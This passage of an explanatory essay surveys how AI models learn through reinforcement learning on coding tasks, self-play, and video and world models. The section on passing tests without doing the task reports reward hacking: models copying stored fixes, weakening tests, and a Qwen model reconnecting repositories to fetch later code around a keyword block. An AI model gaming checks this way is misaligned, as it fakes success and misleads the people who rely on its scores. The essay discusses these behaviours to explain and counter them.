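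Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If a repair takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the whole repair about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model will succeed more than one time in three. Training hasn't taught the model any new steps, but a user who would almost never have got a complete repair before can now usually get one by asking two or three times.

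The advantage formula also allows for more than this. A task that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, so progress on it has to come from elsewhere. For example, a model might learn on easy bugs to run all the tests before submitting, and then solve a harder bug because of that habit. To show that this happens, researchers need tasks that the original model fails even after a very large number of tries, and they need to check that it didn't fail only because its answers were in the wrong format.

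### Does it generalise better than fine-tuning?

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) sums up a popular view of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here means training on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning (RL). In a card game and a navigation task, Chu and colleagues found that what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to changed rules and unfamiliar images, while fine-tuned models tended to fit the training examples. They also found that fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning helped, because it got the model to answer in a stable format.

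Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison for software. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same Llama model on worked solutions to tasks from the same pull requests, mixed with other coding and general data. They then gave each model one try at each bug in SWE-bench Verified, with the right files already in its context. The original model repaired 5.4% of the bugs, the fine-tuned one 29.6%, and the one trained with reinforcement learning 34.8%.

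Much of the improvement probably came from learning the required format. The original model wrote a correctly formatted repair only 12.2% of the time, against about 96% for the other two. About 44% of its correctly formatted repairs worked, compared with 36% for the model with reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that the original model was better at programming, because it may have got the format right mainly on easy problems. Because formatting improved so much, the jump from 5.4% to 34.8% is a poor measure of how much the model learned about fixing bugs.

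The team also tested the three models on work they had not been trained for in this experiment (scores in percent):

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, using code libraries (two versions) | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's input / output | 60.5 / 61.9 | 68.4 / 75.1 | 71.6 / 75.5 |
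| MATH, answer in the required format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, other answer format also accepted | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Reinforcement learning did best or tied for best in every row. The claim that fine-tuning made the model worse on average is less certain, because it depends on the strict mathematics score, where the fine-tuned model lost points for how it wrote its answers. With the lenient score, its average over the five kinds of task is about 0.7 points above the original model's. Fine-tuning made the model better at predicting what programs do and somewhat worse at writing them.

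The variety of demonstrations also matters. When the Qwen team wrote the tool commands in more formats but kept the amount of training data the same, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose. Some apparent memorising may therefore come from narrow data rather than from fine-tuning itself. Developers usually combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Qwen and DeepSeek both fine-tuned on demonstrations first, and Qwen went back to distillation after reinforcement learning to combine several specialised models into one.

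### When the tests are wrong

A verifiable reward is only as reliable as the check that produces it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, found that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The benchmark is built from the history of real repositories, and the best models' score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

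An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigating agents ran tests on them and read the models' failed attempts, then a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task. Based on their verdicts, 249 tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark, were broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the audit could have missed some faults.

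The auditors found four main kinds of fault. For the date bug, they might look like this:

- The test is too strict. It demands a function with a particular name, which the description never mentions, and rejects a correct repair that uses another name.
- The description is incomplete. A hidden test expects a warning when a customer has no region setting, but nothing in the task suggests that.
- The test covers too little. It checks only the British customer, so a model can pass by breaking the date for everyone in America.
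- The description is misleading. It asks for the day to come first in all files, while the tests require a different order for American customers.

These faults can raise or lower a score. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes could be correct repairs that happened to meet an unstated requirement, and others could be incomplete repairs that passed a weak test.

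SWE-bench Pro was itself the recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the older benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems or solutions in training. OpenAI also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct fixes. At least 16% of the whole benchmark therefore had this flaw, even though people had already checked it by hand to remove such problems.

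Both audits concern benchmarks, and the share of faulty tasks in training collections could be higher or lower. But the same kind of fault does more harm in training, because the model learns from it. Suppose only the British test exists, and two attempts out of eight pass by swapping the day and the month. Each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, and the model becomes more likely to make a careless repair. Similarly, a test that is too strict can give a correct repair an advantage of −0.58. Developers can discard doubtful tasks by the thousand more easily than benchmark maintainers can. The Qwen team uses an agent to look for ambiguous task descriptions and tests that do not match the descriptions.

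### Passing the test without doing the task

Even a good test usually checks the final state of the repository, not how the model reached it. A model can sometimes copy the original developer's fix from a stored later version of the code. If it can edit the tests, it can weaken them. It can also write code that returns the right answer only for the tested dates. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking.

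The model can learn to cheat without intending to. Suppose it tries to write a repair and fails in seven attempts, then finds the stored repair in the eighth. The eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, which makes the model more likely to look for stored repairs next time. As it does this more often, its score rises just as it would if the model were getting better at programming.

The Qwen team saw this happen even though, before training, it had removed the usual routes from each repository to later versions of its code. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, the model found new routes, such as reconnecting its copy of a repository to the public original. The agents needed the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team could not cut it off. Instead, it added a rule that blocks any command combining a repository's address with certain network tools and gives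 the model the reason. After reading attempts by hand, the team reported that it had effectively eliminated the behaviour. However, the rule matches particular words, so a different route could require a different rule, and nobody could tell from the scores that one was needed.

Other safeguards change the environment. Wei and colleagues' 2026 system deletes the repository's history before each attempt. It also restores the original test files before scoring, so an agent gains nothing by editing them.

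Agents that build environments can take shortcuts too. Some of Qwen's agents wrote verification scripts that only superficially distinguished the buggy code from the fixed code. In response, the team added automatic checks for scripts that did not work and trained a separate model to build better environments.

Scores from another model are even easier to exploit. DeepSeek therefore avoided them for reasoning tasks. It used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final training stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Cursor does score style and communication, and its researchers watch for odd habits during training. At one point its model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. It also tended to write to-do lists and leave the items unfinished, so Cursor added a penalty for this.

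## Learning from tasks the system sets itself

A model that trains on prepared tasks eventually solves most of them, and then someone has to find harder ones. In self-play, a system creates its own practice, either by playing a game against a copy of itself or by setting problems that it then tries to solve. If the problems get harder as the system improves, they form a curriculum.

The difficulty has to keep up because, as with prepared tasks, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. If it solves a task with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of a mixed group is:

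```
P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G
```

The chance that eight attempts at a task include both a success and a failure is 99% if the model solves the task half the time and 83% if it solves it 20% of the time. The chance falls to 15% if the model solves the task 2% or 98% of the time. A bug that is useful practice today may therefore be nearly useless after more training, once the model almost always fixes it. In a board game, by contrast, a copy of the learner is always an opponent of the right strength.

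### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, a program by Google-owned DeepMind, won four of five games against the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. DeepMind had first trained its early Go programs on more than 100,000 games between human experts, according to the news article *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*.

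A year later, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Given the rules, it began with random moves and played only against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and used a neural network to judge the positions. Training then adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search had selected. After three days and about five million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days and about 30 million games, it was stronger than every earlier version.

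The score shows that a program can reach superhuman play without learning from human games. It doesn't measure how much those games had limited AlphaGo, because the two programs also differed in design.

People still supplied the rules of Go and the definition of winning. The rules determine exactly what follows each move, so the program also had a perfect simulator. It played five million games in three days, about 19 per second, and each had an indisputable result.

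### The case for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI should learn from experience in this way far beyond games. They say that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but that human data does not yet contain new theorems and technologies. The experiments on imitators weaken this argument only slightly, because the models in them combined what people already knew.

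Silver and Sutton say that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They also say that progress from supervised learning on human data is demonstrably slowing, though their essay includes no measurement of this.

A source of data that replaces human examples has to improve along with the learner, because the learner will outgrow any fixed method of generating examples. An agent's own experience does improve in this way, since the agent gets into new situations as it becomes stronger. The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that performed at medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software.

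Learning from experience also requires a score, which Silver and Sutton think should come from the consequences of an action. If an expert rates a cake recipe just by reading it, the system can't discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly dismisses. It could if somebody baked the cake and reported how it tasted, because that feedback, though still from a person, measures a result. Silver and Sutton conclude that agents already operating computers could learn from such signals over months or years, and that today's technology is a sufficient basis for this, given the right algorithms.

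One objection is that language models start from human text. Even AlphaProof started from human proofs, so it is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. The starting point matters because a model that typed random characters would almost never repair a bug, so it would have no successes to learn from. The objection does not refute the main proposal, since a system could start from human text and get most of its later data from experience. But AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence for what such a system could do. Silver's new company intends to use no pretraining or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. The announcement reports no results.

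A more serious difficulty is that most work has no win condition. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They suggest using a neural network to turn a user's goal into a score. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. A Spanish tutor could use exam results in the same way, but it might then teach exam tricks and neglect conversation. Silver and Sutton compare this to people gaming the goals they are set, and say that adjusting the score can often correct the problem but can't guarantee a good result.

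Real consequences also take time. Silver and Sutton mention that drug trials cannot finish overnight and suggest that such delays might slow runaway progress. The delays limit learning too, since a fitness assistant that waits a month for each result gets twelve a year from each user.

Programming avoids much of this trouble, because tests give a quick result that resembles a win or a loss.

### Absolute Zero

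Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both set and solve small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. The model might write a program and an input, which Python runs to find the output. In its other role, it has to work out one of the three from the rest. Python checks the answer. The model's reward for setting a puzzle depends on s, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

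```
reward for a puzzle = 0        if s = 0 or s = 1
                      1 − s    otherwise
```

The model receives the largest reward for setting the hardest puzzles that it can sometimes solve. Two models with 7 billion weights each practised only on code, but their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The method's average score across mathematics and coding was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on human-selected questions.

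"Zero data" refers only to the puzzles, since the starting models had already been pretrained and people chose Python and the kinds of puzzle. Wei and colleagues describe another limitation in their 2026 work on self-play. Someone who only used a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but would miss the knowledge in real software, such as why an invoicing program needs a region setting.

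### Planting bugs in real repositories

Self-play SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues built in response, trains a model in real code repositories. They started with a version of Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion weights, that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They gave the model a ready-made environment for each repository but no bug reports, and it had to find the existing tests and work out how to run them.

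With the date-parsing program, one round might go like this:

1. The model, prompted to plant a bug, explores the repository and selects tests that pass. It writes a script to run them and a program to read the results.
2. It breaks the code, for example by deleting the region check from both the invoice and the reminder code.
3. It removes or weakens some tests, such as the American customer's, to hide the bug.
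4. Software checks that the bug is valid.
5. The same model, prompted to repair bugs, receives the broken program and the changes that would restore the missing tests. It usually makes eight attempts to get all the tests to pass.
6. Training adjusts the shared weights using the scores from both roles.

The system can build another bug from a failed repair. If the model's repair swaps the day and the month everywhere, for example, its next task is to fix the program with that mistake in it. Such a mistake looks more like an error a programmer might make than a block of missing code does. The team stopped after one such step to avoid duplicating existing bugs.

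The validity checks confirm that enough tests pass before the change, that enough of them fail afterwards, and that weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures. Another check restores the altered files one at a time. For example, if the model broke both the invoice file and the reminder file, restoring only the invoice file should make at least one failing test pass. If it doesn't, the invoice file wasn't contributing to the bug, and the system rejects the task.

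A valid bug then earns a reward based on s, the share of repairs that work:

```
reward for a bug = −1           if a validity check fails
                   −0.8         if s = 0 or s = 1
                   1 − 1.8·s    otherwise
```

The model earns 0.775 for planting a bug that one of eight repair attempts fixes, and −0.575 if seven fix it. Aiming for one success is risky, because when each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of working, all eight fail about 34% of the time. If p is the chance that a single attempt works, the average reward is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. When repairing, the model gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, so it benefits from easier bugs, whereas it benefits from harder ones when planting them.

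### Comparison with human-written issues

To test whether these tasks were as good as ordinary ones, the team trained a second copy of the starting model in the same environments with the same settings. This baseline received issue descriptions that people had written or selected, along with the matching tests and the commands to run them.

Self-play raised the starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the self-play model stayed ahead of the baseline throughout training on both. The comparison seems, if anything, to favour the baseline, because the benchmark problems are written in ordinary language and the self-play model had practised only on problems presented as changes to tests. Faulty benchmark tasks make the exact scores less trustworthy, but both models were tested on the same tasks.

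The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Training only the bug-planting role made the model worse at repairs. Training only on repairs, using bugs saved from an earlier self-play run, was less effective than producing new bugs during training. But rewarding bugs for having the right difficulty worked about as well as rewarding every valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the model too little information about how to write a better bug. They add that tasks of the wrong difficulty waste effort but do no harm.

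The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. When simply told to add bugs, the model tended to make trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and learned less from repairing them. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and adding the option of undoing past changes from the repository's history worked best. Although the model made the tasks, people's ideas about what makes a good bug clearly affected how much it learned.

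### Bringing back a teacher

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how many self-made bugs a model could learn from. Across 63 groups of four repair attempts, all four failed in 47 groups and all four succeeded in three. Only the other 13 groups, about a fifth, had mixed results.

A second model can help when all of a student model's attempts fail. Under the same limits, a fixed teacher model repaired 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four tries, which gave the student successful repairs to copy. The researchers briefly fine-tuned the student on these repairs and retested it on five of the tasks. On three of them, it now succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

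SWE-growth does this in repeated rounds. A model plants bugs in real repositories, starting from 101 issues that developers had already fixed. If the student fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains on the teacher's repairs and then tries again. Tasks with mixed results go on to reinforcement learning if the teacher still does better on them. The bug-planting model earns a reward when its task is useful for either kind of training.

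The scores below are percentages, measured after the initial preparation and two further rounds. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and SWE-growth did not train on the benchmark's tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Self-play with teacher demonstrations added | 29.9 | 14.7 |
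| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| Teacher demonstrations only | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| The teacher itself | 38.5 | 42.1 |

The advantage over demonstrations alone is small on SWE-bench Pro, given that repeated evaluations of the same model typically differed by about a point. The gap is much larger on Terminal-Bench, where training on the teacher's demonstrations alone left the student slightly below its starting score. Self-play may have helped the student apply what it learned to different work. However, the demonstration-only model also trained on 6,805 other tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-play.

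The row for self-play without a teacher gives results for the team's own version of Self-play SWE-RL. That version gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, while Wei and colleagues reported a gain of 7.8. They used a different starting model and a much larger training run, with 512 specialised chips and 150 training steps, whereas one reinforcement-learning stage in SWE-growth used just nine mixed groups. The small gain therefore does not show that self-play without a teacher fails at scale.

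A student can learn from a teacher that is weaker overall. In a separate test on 688 tasks, the student solved 195 before training and the teacher solved 192. After training with that teacher, the student solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. Some of the 25 could be luck, because each model had one try at each task.

### How self-play can stall

A system that sets its own tasks can exploit its rules without producing anything useful, whereas in Go a move that exploits the rules to win is good play. Wei and colleagues point out that the role that plants bugs could make the date function return a random wrong answer about three times in four, then make the whole repository unreadable so that nobody could find the change. About a quarter of repairs would pass by chance, so the bug-planting role would receive close to its highest reward while the repairing role learned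 nothing. They did not observe this, and doubt that a model unaware of its training setup would devise it.

A system can also get stuck in a simpler way, by varying only one thing about its tasks. It could keep multiplication hard by making the numbers longer, or keep programming hard by hiding the same kind of bug more thoroughly each time. The tasks would stay at the right difficulty but lose their variety. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend drawing on many real repositories and keeping the part of the system that plants bugs close to its original instructions. They also advise against pushing self-play to its limit, although doing so worked for Go.

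Variety did decline somewhat. When asked to write issue descriptions, the model copied from the tests, wrote incoherent text and began repeating the same patterns. In SWE-growth, the few tasks with mixed results came mostly from a handful of source issues, even though the researchers had sampled four programming languages equally.

Longer training has not yet solved these problems. Self-play SWE-RL eventually became unstable and produced gibberish, which prevented the team from scaling it further. Liang and colleagues stopped each run when its results levelled off on a separate set of tasks. Starting with 1,000 issues rather than 101 gave a higher score on SWE-bench Pro (33.3% compared with 32.0%) but a lower one on Terminal-Bench (16.1% compared with 17.5%).

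### Who supplies what in Self-play SWE-RL

The five parts of learning show how much of the work moved from people to the system.

| Part | What people supplied | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The data for its earlier training, and the repositories | Found relevant code and tests in each repository |
| Tasks | Instructions for planting bugs, and minimum requirements | Planted the bugs |
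| Feedback | The repositories' tests, the validity checks and the reward formulas | Selected tests and wrote the scripts to run them |
| What to learn, and when | The choice of skill, the training method and the schedule | Chose which code to break |
| Retention | The procedure for updating the weights | Kept the results in its weights |

The model took over most of the work of making tasks. It had less control over feedback, because a planted bug was valid only if existing tests could detect it. The model therefore could not create bugs to practise on in untested parts of the program.

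The repositories also served as general practice, whereas the new employee is learning one company's program. Wei and colleagues came closer to her situation by training on earlier versions of just 23 repositories that appear in the benchmarks. This did no better than training on a larger number of unrelated repositories. They think 23 repositories probably did not offer enough variety.

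## Learning by watching

An imitator that only watches sees the results of the demonstrator's actions and has to work out the actions themselves, which a log of commands would record exactly. A child watching an adult tie a shoelace sees the lace move but not the adult's muscle commands, and the child's hands are smaller. Similarly, a screen recording of a programmer fixing the date bug shows the code changing and the tests passing, but not the keys she pressed.

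Recordings without commands are far more plentiful than recordings with them, and people seem to learn a great deal by watching. In *Learning From Observation*, an essay looking ahead to 2020, LeCun points out that many people learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while imitation learning needed hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning millions. He attributes the difference to the model of the world that new drivers already have, which they began building as infants, when they could hardly act on anything.

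### Predicting what is hidden

In self-supervised learning, software hides part of a text or video, and the model learns to predict the hidden part from the rest. The original serves as the correct answer. The best-known example is language model pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, so it can split the probability between "cat" and "dog" when either would fit.

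Unlike text, video has no fixed vocabulary from which to predict what comes next. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to flutter left or right, so that one pixel in the next frame will be either black (0) or white (1). A model that minimizes squared error will predict 0.5, a grey that never occurs. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible frames. He would rather have the model predict an abstract representation, a list of numbers that keeps the predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a thrown ball, and omits unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf.

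Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model in this way at Meta. Their objective is roughly:

```
minimise  | P( E(x), m ) − E′(y) |     over the hidden patches
```

Here y is a complete video, x is the same video with patches removed, and m marks where the patches were. The encoder E turns video into a representation, and the predictor P fills in the representation of the missing patches. E and P could bring the error to zero by producing the same numbers for every video. To prevent this, training takes its targets from E′, a copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow E's, and treats those targets as fixed.

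The training collection held 22 million videos, totalling over a million hours. Nobody labelled them for this purpose, but the team still shaped the collection by using software to pick YouTube scenes that resembled existing research datasets and by manually tuning how often each source appeared.

### Choosing an action by imagining its result

Predicting what will happen if a robot moves its arm to the left requires a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. The ability to fill in a video isn't enough. Assran and colleagues kept their encoder fixed and trained a second network as the world model, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had operated remotely.

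The team calls this video unlabelled, meaning that nobody told the network which task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded. But the recordings included the arm's position in every frame, and the team calculated each action from the change in position. The network therefore learned from recorded actions, from both failed and successful runs.

To move a cup, the system works like this:

1. A person supplies a picture of the goal.
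2. Software samples 800 possible arm movements, and the world model predicts the representation that each would lead to.
3. The software keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal's representation and samples new ones around them. It does this ten times.
4. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture, and returns to step 2.

The team tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The system grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, compared with 15% and 0% for Octo, a robot model trained by imitation. The system picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo. These figures are rough, since each is based on only 20 trials.

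For picking and placing, people helped the robot by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

Video doesn't directly show how hard a hand is squeezing, either. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compares a later version, V-JEPA 2.1, with a model that also learned from some touch data, using the same planning method for both. On a task that required lifting an object at least 10 cm without exceeding a force limit, the model with touch succeeded in 43 of 50 scenes and V-JEPA 2.1 in 27. On a second task the scores were 42 and 23.

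### Working out the missing actions

Another way to use silent video is to guess what the person in it did. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, tried this at OpenAI with the video game Minecraft. They paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, then trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from what happened. It has an easier job than an imitator:

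```
imitator:                 P( action at time t | frames up to t )
inverse dynamics model:   P( action at time t | frames before and after t )
```

A model that imitates a player has to predict what the player intends to do, whereas the inverse dynamics model can use later frames to infer what the player did. For example, if a block of wood breaks in the next frame, the player was almost certainly hitting it.

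The model trained on 1,962 hours of recorded play and identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an imitator on the labelled video. Further tests suggested that 100 hours of recorded play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to label the video nearly as well.

From watching alone, the imitator made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. After further fine-tuning and about 1.3 million episodes of reinforcement learning in the game, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for people given the same goal. Reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward, so practice needed the starting point that the videos provided.

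Some newer systems can start learning without recorded actions. They learn codes for whatever seems to cause the change from one frame to the next. One weakness of this approach, according to *Olaf-World* (2026), is that a code is useful for control only if it means the same thing in different settings. To control a particular robot, a developer must also connect the codes to its motors.

### Practising inside a world model

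An agent can also practise inside a world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. They first trained a world model on recorded play, then trained it to predict the players' actions and rewards. Finally, Dreamer 4 practised by reinforcement learning on game sequences that the world model generated.

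In the real game, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in about seven of 1,000 hour-long episodes (0.7%). It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of episodes, while an imitator built on Google's Gemma 3 model did so in 11%. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that agents using an earlier Dreamer found diamonds without any human data, but they acted in the game for 100 million steps. A half-trained robot making that many attempts would break things, which is why Hafner and colleagues wanted to learn from recordings alone.

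Their diamond-finding agent used recorded actions for all 2,541 hours of play and records of when players obtained each item. In a separate experiment, the team gave the world model all the video but only some of the actions. With 100 hours of actions, it got 85% or 100% of the benefit of the full set, depending on how they measured the accuracy of its predicted images. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game that it had seen only in video without recorded actions, with 76% to 80% of the full benefit. This experiment tested only prediction, so it doesn't show that an agent could find diamonds with so few recorded actions.

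### A robot that predicts video

One of the strongest results from 2026 comes from Nvidia. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started with a video generator that had already trained on large amounts of web video. They then trained it on about 500 hours of robot data to produce the next stretch of video and the matching arm movements together. In effect, their system, DreamZero, divides the problem in two:

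```
P(video, actions | past, instruction)
   = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | past, video)
```

The first factor generates video of the task going well, and the second is an inverse dynamics model like the one in VPT. After each short sequence of movements, real camera frames replace the generated ones, so errors in the video don't build up.

In tests by its developers, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on average on new tasks and in new surroundings as leading robot models first trained on still images and text. They also found that video alone, either 12 minutes of people or 20 minutes of another robot, improved its performance on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 30 to about 43.

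The systems differ too much for a contest, but the table shows how much each still relied on recorded actions.

| System | Silent video | Recorded actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | About 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours; about 100 might do | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, after practice in the game |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours | Under 62 hours | Picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65% |
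| Dreamer 4 | None for the diamond agent | 2,541 hours | Diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes |
| DreamZero | Web video used to train the generator | About 500 hours, plus 30 minutes to adapt to a new robot | More than twice the progress of leading rivals on new tasks |

DreamZero also complicates LeCun's case against generating video. Ye and colleagues found that better video generation led directly to better robot control, which would be surprising if predicting visual detail were a dead end. In LeCun's favor, Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 outperformed Cosmos, a video generator that they had adapted for robot planning. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and placed the cup in 80% of trials, while Cosmos took four minutes per action and never placed it. But Cosmos had no training in choosing actions, whereas DreamZero generates them directly, so the comparison is weak evidence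 about DreamZero.

Video can supply behaviour that demonstrations leave out. People in videos often miss an object and grab again. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports that a robot model pretrained on such videos reopened its gripper and tried again after a failed grasp. Two rival models didn't, because their demonstrations contained no second attempts. Retrying didn't always raise the success rate, since the model and one rival both succeeded about half the time at picking up a banana. Video pretraining can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *JEPA-VLA* (2026), adding V-JEPA 2's representations let a robot beat the baseline at moving a bowl using a fifth of the training runs.

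### What watching can't settle

Dupoux and colleagues write that one limit of learning by observation is the difficulty of telling correlation from causation. Suppose a model watches thousands of programmers fix bugs, and some of them reset the test database before running the tests. The tests pass 78% of the time after a reset and 42% of the time without one. Watching more video may not help the model tell whether the resets cause the difference.

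One explanation is that resetting works, because old data in the database makes good repairs fail. Another is that half the programmers are careful and half are in a hurry. Careful programmers reset the database 80% of the time and write repairs that pass 90% of the time. Those in a hurry reset it 20% of the time, and their repairs pass 30% of the time. If the reset itself does nothing, the model still sees:

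```
pass rate after a reset:     0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%
pass rate without a reset:   0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%
```

Both explanations fit the recordings equally well, and a million more recordings would give the same two percentages. A coding assistant can find out which is right by flipping a coin before each test run and resetting the database only on heads. If resetting works, the pass rates will again be about 78% with a reset and 42% without; if not, the two rates will be the same. Fifty runs with a reset and fifty without would usually be enough.

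Using a coin flip to decide whether to reset the database makes the reset independent of the quality of the repair. If the assistant reset the database only when it was confident in its repair, its own actions would recreate the original confusion, because resets would again go along with better repairs. Watching can be enough if the recordings show which programmers are careful, because the model can then compare careful programmers who reset the database with careful ones who didn't.

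Hafner and colleagues guarded against a related problem in Dreamer 4. If the world model's input included the task of finding diamonds, the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear during that task, whatever the player does. They therefore left the task out of its input. They also trained it on ordinary stretches of play, because a model trained on selected successes would make optimistic predictions.

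The way people collect data affects how well a model represents what it watches, as well as what it learns about cause and effect. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test in which a model related to V-JEPA watched a simulated arm with two joints. When the arm had explored its positions evenly, the researchers could recover the joint angles from the model's representation almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. R² never exceeded 0.5 when the arm was pursuing a goal, as people are in most videos of them.

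### Watching programs run

For a coding model, the closest thing to video is an execution trace, a record of what a program does line by line. With the original date bug, part of a trace might look like this:

```
line executed                  variables afterwards
parts = text.split("/")        parts = ["03", "04", "2026"]
month = parts[0]               month = "03"
day = parts[1]                 day = "04"
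```

The value "03" does not appear in the code itself. To predict the right-hand column, a model has to work out what each line does, and for a British customer it would encounter the mistake on the second line.

Meta's researchers built Code World Model around this idea and released it in September 2025. An earlier version was the starting point for Self-play SWE-RL. Between ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a large number of Python traces and on records of software agents working in isolated copies of repositories. In a trace, the line of code is the action and the variables are the next state, so no action is missing. The finished model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified with extra computation at test time. That score reflects the whole training process, including reinforcement learning, so it can't be credited to traces alone. Better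 prediction also may not lead to better programming, as with Wei and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model.

Traces also avoid much of the difficulty of identifying causes. To check whether the region setting affects the date, anyone can change the setting and run the function again with almost no effort.

A repository's history is more like silent video with most of the frames missing. The entry for the date repair would show the old lines, the new lines and perhaps a short message, but not the failed attempt to swap the day and month or the search for the region setting. A model could try to reconstruct those steps, as VPT did for Minecraft. But VPT had 20 frames for every second of play, whereas one repository entry can cover a whole afternoon, and many different sequences of steps can lead to the same repair. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the recorded repair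 or its tests.

### Is text too poor a source?

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI, and considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In talks, he has supported this view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second:

```
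16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes
```

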